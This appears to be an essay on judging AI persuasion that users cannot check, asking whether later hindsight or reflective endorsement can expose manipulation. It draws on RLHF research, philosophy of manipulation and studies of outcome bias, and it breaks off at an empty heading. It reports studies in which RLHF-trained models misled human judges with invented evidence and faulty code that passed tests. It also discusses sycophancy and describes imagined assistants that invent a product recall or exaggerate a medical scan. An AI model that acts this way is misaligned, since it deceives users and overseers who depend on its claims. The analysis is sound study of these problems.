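# Hindsight and reflective endorsement as tests of AI persuasion the person could not check

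## Why people are asked again after an AI has persuaded them

People act on answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly turn to an assistant about things they do not already know. This makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. *Uncheckable persuasion* is influence on a belief through claims or arguments that the person lacked the knowledge, time or access to verify. Some of it misleads people, but some is harmless or even welcome, since nobody can check everything. One proposal for telling the two apart is to ask the person, once she knows more, whether she still endorses her change of mind.

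### A crack in the wall

A homeowner finds a diagonal crack in a load-bearing brick wall. She photographs it, measures its width with a ruler and asks an AI assistant whether she needs a repair. The assistant estimates the weight of the roof and the floor above, converts that into pressure on the brickwork, compares the pressure with the strength of old brick, and concludes that the wall carries a small fraction of what it could bear. It adds that the crack dates from settlement long ago and that she can leave it alone. She cancels the engineer's visit she had meant to pay for.

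She could not follow the numbers, though she understood the sentences around them. She does not know whether the formula applies to cracked masonry. She also does not know that the strength of the brick may be irrelevant, because what usually matters with such a crack is whether the ground underneath is still moving.

The usual way to decide whether the assistant manipulated the homeowner is to ask whether she was moved by reasons she could weigh. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) separates rational persuasion from manipulation, which typically bypasses a person's rational capabilities, for instance by misrepresenting information or exploiting her biases. By that standard, the homeowner's case could count as either. The whole argument was on the screen, and she read it, thought about it and drew the conclusion it supported. But she could not follow the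 argument, so its content can hardly have persuaded her. She was persuaded because it looked like engineering. The same paper lists "perceived knowledgeability" among the ways an assistant could come to influence people. Yet deferring to apparent expertise is often sensible. She would have deferred to a human engineer's report in the same way, and few people would call that manipulation.

Gabriel and colleagues also distinguish reasons from merely apparent reasons. Someone who is told that the weather is nice, when it is not, uses her rational faculties on something that only looks like a reason. The homeowner had a reason if the calculation is sound and only an apparent one if it contains an error, but she can't tell which, because reading it felt the same either way. So the question about manipulation may well have an answer, but it depends on a fact about the wall, which nobody could find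 by examining her state of mind during the conversation.

Experiments suggest that people in her position struggle to tell good arguments from bad. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them, and half of the AI answers they were shown were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 54.2 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted 58.0 percent, and they called the explanation helpful 83 percent of the time, the highest rate for any kind of explanation. Those who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 46.9 percent. Each group had only 25 people, or about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so the four-point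 rise could easily be chance. The high helpfulness ratings are harder to dismiss as chance, even though the explanations did not clearly help participants catch errors.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI instructed to argue for a given answer, true or false. In the first experiment, on a final question that participants had felt unsure about, the AI won them over 82 percent of the time when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across the experiments, people learned to rely on a consistently accurate assistant more than on a consistently wrong one (67 against 21 percent of the time), but only when the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48 percent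 of the time, and the always-right one 38 percent. These were puzzles with nothing at stake, and a homeowner might take more care over her own wall. Still, finding out the truth afterwards improved people's judgement, and more conversation alone did not improve it.

### How training on ratings favours whatever convinces

When people are asked also matters to developers, because many train their models on people's ratings. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much.

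Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what these steps do to a bias in the ratings. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ stands for how hard the developer optimises.

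Suppose the assistant can send the homeowner either the confident calculation or a cautious reply advising her to call an engineer, and that before training it sends each half the time. Raters who cannot check the calculation prefer the confident reply in 60 percent of comparisons, or by odds of 1.5 to 1. Training then changes the odds that the assistant sends the confident reply from even to $1.5^{\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 1$ it sends that reply 60 percent of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ it does so 88 percent of the time. Whether the wall is sound does not enter the calculation. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak optimisation, training makes a trait more common if answers with that trait score higher on average than answers without it. If raters reliably preferred accuracy, the same effect would benefit the homeowner.

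A rating given on the spot cannot reliably reward accuracy when the rater has no way to check it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ratings by when they are given. *Foresight feedback* is given before the outcome is known, and is formally the benefit the rater expects given her beliefs at the end of the conversation. The assistant's answer has just shaped those beliefs, so the assistant can earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by raising her hopes. If the homeowner rates the reply five minutes after reading it, for example, her rating mostly reflects her relief. *Hindsight feedback* is given after the rater has seen the outcome, real or simulated. Training on simulated outcomes, called hindsight simulation, is covered in its own section.

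There is some evidence that satisfaction and misleading language rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above 80 percent. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) in a set of shopping conversations.

### The 2024 experiment and what became of it

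*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to show this effect with human judges, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The study compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the second it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience as judges, gave them three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

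| Task | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved of the models' work more often after training, although the work had barely improved. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and that their faulty programs passed the few tests the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly more time on the programs after RLHF than before, so they had not become lazier.

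Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attributed a significant part of the findings to major bugs. During training, the code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for one of the question-answering experiments, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

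The original team replied that real raters have no time to check long articles either. That is a fair reason to use a reward model that cannot check the answers, but it doesn't address the problem that the model being trained could not find the truth even if honesty were rewarded. The experiment is probably best read as an example of training where the judge cannot check the answer and the model often has no way to know it. It is much weaker evidence of how far ordinary RLHF pushes models towards deception.

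Later studies also make the effect of RLHF look smaller than early accounts suggested, at least for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. Most of it was present before training on preferences began, and that training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three large collections of ratings leaned only weakly towards the more agreeable answer, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, ratings from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable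 one, by 23.4 percentage points.

The homeowner had no opinion about the wall for the assistant to flatter, so her case differs from sycophancy, and these results leave open how much RLHF adds to uncheckable persuasion. The reason for asking her again holds either way, because a calculation error unrelated to training on human ratings would have left her just as convinced and just as unable to detect it.

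### Three ways of asking again

In all three tests, the homeowner is asked whether she still endorses her change of mind. The *outcome test* takes place several years later, when it is known whether the crack widened. The *debrief test* takes place after a structural engineer has inspected the wall and explained which parts of the calculation were right and what was missing from it. The *rebuttal test* takes place after she has read the best arguments that the wall does need repair.

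All three tests rest on the intuition that a person who knows more is a better judge of what was done to her. They appeal partly because they leave the verdict to her. An outside expert could declare the advice good or bad, but the expert does not know how much risk she was willing to live with or what else she needed the money for. The tests also provide some information about whether her apparent reason was a real one, which the original conversation did not.

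The intuition is easier to accept for the wall than for the assistant's influence on her. An engineer can teach her a good deal about foundations without explaining why she believed the assistant. After a few dry years, she may know more about the wall but no more about the quality of the advice.

A test can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can raise a *false alarm*, condemning legitimate influence. Suppose the calculation was sound and the assistant was frank about its limits, but two years later a neighbour digs out a basement and the wall shifts. The homeowner, facing a large bill, says the assistant misled her. The test can also produce a *miss*, clearing influence that was manipulative or misleading. Suppose instead that the assistant ignored the clay under the house, which shrinks in dry weather. Several wet summers keep the clay swollen and the wall still, and she recommends the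 assistant to her friends.

Both labels require a standard other than her answer. Someone can call the first case a false alarm only if they know by other means that the advice was good when she received it, which usually means finding an expert who can check the calculation she could not. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment by using questions with known answers, but nobody has checked most of the advice people take from an assistant. Counting only one kind of error would not help much either, since a test that flagged every case of persuasion as bad would never produce a miss.

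## What a person endorses when they endorse a change of belief

Suppose someone asks the homeowner three years later whether she still endorses her change of mind, and she says yes. She might mean that she still thinks the wall is sound, that the assistant dealt with her fairly, or just that she is pleased to have saved the engineer's fee. The assistant's conduct could justify one of these answers and not the others, so a yes alone is hard to interpret.

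### Belief, influence and result

*Endorsing the belief* means still holding it after learning the new information. *Endorsing the influence* means approving of how the person came to hold it. *Gladness about the result* means being pleased with what followed, whatever the person thinks of the belief or the influence. With ordinary advice the three usually go together, so a single question can seem enough to cover them all. They differ when a bad method happens to work or a good one fails.

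A man who has had headaches for weeks blames his pillow. An AI assistant tells him that the manufacturer has recalled his boiler because it can leak carbon monoxide. No such recall exists, but he calls a technician, who finds a leak. The man still believes that his boiler was leaking, and he is very glad he called. But he has good reason to object to the invented recall, because it would have sounded just as convincing if the boiler had been working properly. His belief also now rests on the technician's meter reading, since the invented recall was never evidence of a leak. Anyone who wants to know whether he still relies on the assistant's argument has to ask him why he believes the boiler was leaking, as well as whether he believes it.

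Honest argument can also lead to a false belief. Suppose a doctor in 1980 tells a patient that stress and excess acid have caused his stomach ulcer, and explains the evidence as well as anyone could at the time. Researchers later trace most ulcers to a bacterium that antibiotics can kill. The patient gives up the belief and may regret his years on antacids, but he has no complaint about how the doctor persuaded him.

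A person can reject a belief and still be glad of what it led to. Suppose a friend falsely tells a woman that a colleague has been asking about her. She agrees to dinner with the colleague, marries him, and learns the truth twenty years later. She immediately stops believing the friend's story but remains as glad as ever about the marriage. She might be grateful to the friend for the lie, or she might trust the friend a little less from then on.

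| Case | Still holds the belief? | Approves of the influence? | Glad about the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented recall, leaking boiler | Yes, on new evidence | Probably not | Yes |
| Honest explanation of the ulcer | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Lie that led to a happy marriage | No | Could go either way | Yes |

A tester who asked only about the belief would wrongly clear the boiler lie and wrongly condemn the doctor. A tester who asked only whether the person was glad would clear both lies. The question about the influence is the most relevant, but people are badly placed to answer it because they need to know how the influence worked. The outcome may also affect their answer.

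### How a desire came about

Philosophers of autonomy have dealt with a similar problem about desires. Harry Frankfurt and others argued that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a difficulty with the word "identifies". If it only means acknowledging that the desire is there, an addict can identify with a craving that controls him. If it means approving of the desire, many traits that are plainly a person's own don't count as hers, because she doesn't approve of them.

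John Christman's answer was to look at the desire's history. His article *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the observation that nobody is self-made, and yet most judgements about a person's welfare or freedom presuppose that her preferences are in some sense her own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

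1. she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance does not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman conceded that his focus on desires had been too narrow. He hoped the model would also cover values, character traits and many other cognitive and psychological states, which presumably include beliefs.

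The conditions classify the boiler and ulcer cases correctly. If the man had watched the assistant invent a recall, he would have resisted the belief, even though it was true. The patient would have had no reason to resist if he had seen his doctor's textbooks.

The homeowner's case is harder because it isn't clear what "attending" to the process covers. If it means watching her own thoughts, she would have noticed that the numbers impressed her even though she could not follow them. She might not have minded, since she takes advice from human engineers the same way. If it also covers what the assistant left out, she would have resisted as soon as she saw that the calculation ignored the ground under the house. So Christman's first condition works for uncheckable persuasion only if someone tells the person facts about the influence that she could not have noticed herself.

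Christman's later version, from 2009, is closer to the idea of asking again. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) explains that the person reflects critically, under a variety of conditions and without distortion, on how she came to have some characteristic. She is autonomous if this would not leave her *alienated* from it, that is, feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Christman wrote this for a person's basic values and commitments, so a belief about brickwork is far too minor for it. It would fit better if an assistant had talked someone out of her religion or into a new career.

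Christman preferred this wording because requiring wholehearted approval would be too strict, since people live with plenty of traits they would not have chosen. Anyone designing a hindsight test faces the same choice. "Do you approve of how the assistant persuaded you?" and "Do you want to repudiate how it persuaded you?" will sort people differently, because someone who doesn't much care will answer no to both, which fails the first test but passes the second.

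Quante objects that the change of wording settles less than it seems to. If only deep alienation counts against autonomy, the standard is too weak, and if any unease counts, it is as demanding as the one it replaced. Most everyday cases fall somewhere in between. He would rather treat a person's attitudes as her own until something specific challenges that. Applied to persuasion, this would mean presuming that influence is legitimate until, say, someone discovers a fabricated source. That seems sensible for ordinary advice, but less so for persuasion the person can't check, because she would have to raise the challenge herself and can't see the grounds for it.

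### Answers given, predicted and imagined

Much of this depends on what a person would say, which can differ from what she does say. *Actual endorsement* is the answer she gives when asked. *Predicted endorsement* is the answer someone else expects her to give. *Idealised endorsement* is the answer she would give if she knew all the relevant facts and reflected on them without distortion.

An AI assistant has to choose its words before the user can look back and judge them, so developers who want it to respect that later judgement have to rely on prediction. The clearest published example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave and is used to train them. It states that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance,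 may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said that she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest.

Askell and colleagues offer a heuristic for recognizing manipulation. Claude should see a "red flag for manipulation" if it is trying to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or if it expects the person to be upset on learning of the influence.

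Discomfort about sharing an influence is a sign of concealment, and expecting the person to be upset is a sign that they would reject the influence. The heuristic needs this second part because people can object to influence that isn't hidden. For example, a user may resent an assistant that openly makes him feel guilty for skipping his exercises. The first part can also raise a false alarm. An assistant might find it awkward to explain that it chose gentle words because a user seemed fragile, even though the user might be grateful.

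Neither part would have helped the homeowner if the assistant had made a mistake. An assistant that has not noticed an error in its calculation would predict that she will be grateful, and would be comfortable showing her the whole calculation, as it did. Askell and colleagues address her problem more directly in other passages, where they want Claude to avoid conveying more confidence than it has. They also accept that people can properly depend on sources they cannot easily verify, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and people's trust responds to whether it is. But here the assistant that persuades her also predicts whether she will be grateful, so the prediction is only as reliable as the assistant.

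Idealised endorsement avoids the persuader's blind spots, but nobody can observe it. Someone has to work out what the person would say, and Quante points out that Christman's account allows an onlooker to reflect on her behalf. The onlooker's own views can easily influence the answer. For example, an onlooker who thinks that sensible people always get a second opinion will imagine that the homeowner thinks so too.

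We can ask what a homeowner who knew everything about her wall would want an assistant to tell someone who knows as little as she did. Asking how she would want to be persuaded herself does not help, because she would no longer need advice. She might well choose an answer that her ignorant self could not check, as long as it was accurate and mentioned that somebody should look at the ground. So idealised endorsement does not rule out persuasion just because the person cannot check it.

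### The argument for asking later

The case for using later answers as a test of manipulation can be set out in three lines:

1. Manipulation is influence that the person would reject if she understood it.
2. The information she gets later gives her that understanding.
3. Therefore, if she later rejects the influence, it was manipulation.

The word "is" in the first line can be read in two ways. It could mean that people would reject all manipulation if they understood it. If so, a person who understands the influence and still approves of it was not manipulated, but rejecting it would not show that she was, since people might also reject influence that isn't manipulation. It could also mean that any influence people would reject if they understood it is manipulation. Only this second claim supports the conclusion, and it is harder to believe than the first.

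An interviewer who discovers how much a candidate's good suit swayed her may wish it had not. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives dressing up for an interview as an example of influence that is not rational persuasion but would be odd to call manipulation. A defender of the argument can reply that the interviewer is rejecting her own bias, not objecting to what the candidate did. That reply works for the suit, but not for a man who never forgives his sister for telling him, accurately and with reasons, that he drinks too much. He understands exactly what she did and objects to it. The defender could add that the rejection must be *reasonable*, but judging that requires deciding whether the sister did anything wrong, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

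The claim that people would reject all manipulation has problems too. A smoker might quit after an assistant exaggerates what his chest scan shows, then learn the truth and approve of the method as well as the result, saying that nothing else would have persuaded him. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be manipulation. Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, which the encyclopedia entry quotes, manipulation must be deceptive and also "contrary to the putative will" of the person, so the smoker's approval could mean that the assistant did not manipulate him. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and on her account his approval makes no difference. Anyone who accepts the first premise therefore takes a side in this dispute.

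On Mills's account, the assistant did not manipulate the homeowner if it miscalculated the load on the wall without any sign that its reasoning was bad, however strongly she objects later. Other philosophers require only that the reasons be bad, not that the manipulator know it, which would make it easier to call the faulty calculation manipulation. The homeowner's reaction could be the same under either definition, so it cannot settle which one is right.

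Some critics doubt reflection itself, because if manipulation or oppression has shaped a person's desires, it may equally have shaped her judgement of them, including her consent to what was done to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy describes the resulting regress, in which each judgement would need a further judgement to validate it. Christman blocks the regress by requiring that nothing distorts the reflection. That is reasonable, but manipulation is itself one of the things that distort reflection, so the account becomes circular if manipulation is defined in terms of undistorted reflection. To avoid the circle, one has to list the distorting factors independently. Exhaustion, intoxication and fear of the person asking would be obvious candidates.

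### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The first premise looks most plausible if manipulation works by concealment. If an influence succeeds only because the person does not see it, showing it to her should stop it from working. Several philosophers define manipulation in roughly this way. Alan Strudler describes it as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum call it hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not, and could not easily become, conscious of.

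Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the name "covertness thesis" to the view that manipulation is hidden by definition, and considers the case for it fairly before rejecting it. The thesis fits the popular image of the manipulator as a puppeteer. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Without the thesis, Klenk sees a dilemma. If someone knows about an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is unclear what was wrong with it. If they do not go along willingly, the influence looks like coercion. The thesis avoids this dilemma by ruling that an influence the person knows about is not manipulation.

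But some manipulation is open. Klenk takes one example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, and he succeeds.

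Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have tried to rescue the hidden-influence account of manipulation by requiring that the intention behind the influence be concealed, rather than the influence itself. Belohrad holds that the manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones, while Whitfield requires only that he be able to deny his real intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone, when everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants. This seems decisive against requiring hidden intentions, at least for anyone who counts nagging as manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats the general point as settled and says that counterexamples have crippled the hidden-influence account and two of its rivals.

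These cases matter for the argument because Janice already knows what her father did and why it worked. If she resents it ten years later, she may have become less afraid of disappointing him, but she has learned no new fact about the influence. Asking her again can still reveal something about her, but we can't expect it to expose manipulation on the grounds that she will finally understand what happened.

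The homeowner is in between, since she read the whole answer but could not see what it left out. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that anyone who holds the hidden-influence view needs to specify what has to be hidden, and suggests three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the influence was generated. The intended outcome was not hidden from her. The mechanism was, but it is also hidden in most cases where a layperson sensibly defers to an expert, so a hidden mechanism cannot be enough to make an influence manipulative.

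Hidden influence can also be innocent. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at an operation and whose contribution the patient never notices. In Klenk's view, manipulation always involves carelessness and is often, but not always, secret. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) wrote *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to improve the definitions in a draft of the European Union's AI law. They treat covertness as a matter of degree and a good proxy for manipulation, but warn that the proxy fails for guilt trips. This is about right for later tests. If something was concealed, it makes sense to ask the person again after disclosing it, but if everything was in the open, a change of heart needs some other explanation.

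### What she learns later, and how she changes

The second premise is that later information lets the person understand the influence. But the homeowner can learn a good deal about her wall without learning why the assistant convinced her. Someone who knows how the assistant produced the answer, such as an experimenter who wrote its instructions, can explain that too in a debriefing, but a structural engineer cannot.

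She may be unable to check the debriefing either. If the engineer talks about clay and shrinkage, she could believe him because he sounds like an engineer, which is also why she believed the assistant. The two sources can still differ in reliability. By the standard that Askell and colleagues set for unverifiable sources, her trust in the engineer is appropriate if he is reliable and she would stop trusting him if she learned he wasn't. The value of her later answer then depends on his reliability, and the fact that she changed her mind twice adds nothing to that value.

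The difference may also come from other changes in her rather than from anything she learns. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows how this can happen to a reasonable person. Harman asks when one may argue from "if I do this, I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do this". The argument seemed sound when Harman used it to decide whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. But a fourteen-year-old might also reason that if she conceives a child, she will love it and be glad she had it. She would be right, but Harman thinks it obvious that she should wait.

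Harman argues that the young mother's later gladness need not be confused. The mother can see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and she can still reasonably prefer the world that has her child in it. She has the same information as before, but she now loves her child. Harman argues the same about parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the adult that the child becomes. That example depends on her view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she knows is controversial.

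A principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires fails in these cases. It holds that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be in no worse a position to know or evaluate things then, she should have that preference now. The matching principle for beliefs holds that if she reasonably expects to have a certain degree of belief later, from at least as good a position, she should have it now. Harman allows that the principle for beliefs may be true. Beliefs always aim at the same truth, but a person can reasonably come to prefer different things as her attachments change.

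Harman writes about decisions a person has yet to make, while persuasion tests concern beliefs someone has already formed, but her point carries over well enough. The woman at the anniversary party reasonably prefers the life she has because of her husband, so her gladness is almost no evidence about whether her friend should have lied. Measuring how glad she is would not help. Harman describes a mother of four, barely making ends meet, who would be more intensely glad to have had a fifth child than to have stopped, although stopping would be wiser. People may also be glad whichever choice they make. The fourteen-year-old who waits will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. Likewise, someone might sincerely thank an assistant ten years after it talked her into emigrating, but she might also have thanked it for talking her out of it.

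Gladness can still be a useful guide. In the case of the paper and the movie, one fact, that things would go better if Harman worked, explains both why she should work and why she would be glad to have done so. Her gladness is then a good sign that she should work, though it isn't what makes working right. Harman lists things that can make gladness unreliable, including misleading evidence, attachment to a loved one, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The homeowner probably has no such attachment to her savings, but if wet summers have kept the clay swollen, her gladness rests on misleading evidence.

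Harman does not settle whether regret can mislead too, so that a person reasonably regrets a choice that was right and turned out for the best. She considers a choice that leads to one's own torture, but finds it an implausible example. If there are no such cases, reasonable regret would be a more dependable sign than reasonable gladness. It would still be a sign only about the choice, so a homeowner who reasonably regrets cancelling the engineer has not yet shown that the assistant misled her.

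Approval of the influence seems to be part belief and part preference, and the wording of the question can favour one or the other. The answer to "Did the assistant leave out anything that would have changed your mind?" is a belief about something that happened. "Are you happy with how it persuaded you?" encourages the person to answer from her present feelings, including any attachments she has formed since. Harman's contrast is a reason to prefer the first wording, even though the answer falls short of full approval or rejection.

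### Definition or evidence

Influence is not legitimate simply because the person says she endorses it. Defining legitimacy by her actual answer would avoid many of these difficulties, since she could never be wrong and there would be no false alarms or misses. But the assistant's advice would then become manipulative on the day a neighbour's digging moved the wall and the homeowner grew angry, and legitimate again if her insurer paid and she calmed down. Whether the assistant manipulated her during the conversation cannot depend on these later events.

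Idealised endorsement makes a better definition because it does not change with the person's mood. Christman's conditions are a serious attempt at something like it, although he claims only that they are sufficient for autonomy. Other philosophers, including Bernard Berofsky, leave endorsement out and equate autonomy with a set of abilities, such as thinking critically and responding to reasons. On a view like theirs, influence would be legitimate if it left those abilities intact, whatever the person felt about it afterwards.

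A tester does not have to settle whether legitimacy consists in idealised endorsement or in something else. On either view, the actual answers she can observe are only evidence of legitimacy. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people reject manipulative influence than legitimate influence. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations were manipulative, and that people later reject the influence in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Of the 26 rejections, 8 (31 percent) follow manipulation. Of the 74 endorsements, 2 (just under 3 percent) do. With these invented figures, an endorsement is fairly reassuring, but a rejection is only a reason to look closer. If manipulated people endorsed the influence as readily as everyone else, the answers would not help the tester detect manipulation.

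The constitution makes what a person would consent to or endorse part of its standard for deception and reliance, but not for manipulation. Askell and colleagues define deception as creating false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening", which explains why a surprise party seems harmless. They define manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and treat the prospect of an upset user as a warning sign. They judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection.

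This unevenness is probably justified. When someone asks for code and does not care to learn programming, whether her reliance is acceptable depends almost entirely on what she would want on reflection. The homeowner's wishes matter too, for instance about how much risk she will accept. But whether the assistant misled her also depends on what it left out and how confident it should have sounded, and an engineer with access to the conversation could examine both without asking her.

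## Judging persuasion by how things turned out

In the outcome test, a person learns what happened and then judges whether she still endorses her change of mind. The test requires that her new belief give her reason to expect something observable, and that she later find out whether it occurred. The homeowner meets both requirements if she mounts a gauge across the crack, because a wall on stable ground should stay still and the gauge will show whether it does.

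To count as evidence for the belief, what she observes must also be less likely if the belief is false. She would expect a crack to hold its width through three wet summers if the wall stood on stable ground, but also if it stood on swollen clay. A crack that doubles in width is much stronger evidence of a problem, because few stable walls do that. So the test may expose bad advice about her wall more readily than it confirms good advice.

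By watching the wall, she learns more about her belief than about how the assistant persuaded her. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave participants the correct answer after every conversation. People whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row realised it was unreliable but could not tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate misleading about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them.

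### Good and bad luck

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

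Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias anyway. The sample was small, at twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, with different people judging the successes and the failures, and found the bias again.

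Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to taking advice. They asked 111 members of a class to imagine that a fellow student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 whenever the student drew a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. When both draws won, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose again and 1 became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had made the better choice, because drawing a black card was a reason to leave the unknown deck. The winning student had left it despite drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

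*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, students read a short passage about the 1814 war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one. In one sample, students who read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Across this and three other events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

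Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. He also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

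The evidence for hindsight bias in this design is less secure than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025), who ran one of the failed replications, concluded that the original result has low replicability.

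Both biases could distort what the homeowner says about her assistant. Suppose its advice was sound, but a neighbour's digging shifts the wall. Outcome bias lowers her opinion of the advice, and hindsight bias makes the digging look like something the assistant should have allowed for, so both push her towards a false alarm. If the assistant was wrong about the clay but wet weather hides the mistake, both biases push her towards a miss. She thinks better of the advice because it worked, and she may feel that the wall was obviously going to be fine. In that case she would think the assistant hardly influenced her and see nothing to object to.

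Correcting one of the biases would probably leave the other in place. In a study of how people looked back on the 2012 London Olympics, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that the perceived success of the Games and their perceived foreseeability had independent effects. A saved transcript would at least keep the homeowner from misremembering what the assistant told her, but it would not record how sure she was at the time, so a tester should ask her that the same day.

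### What one bad outcome is worth

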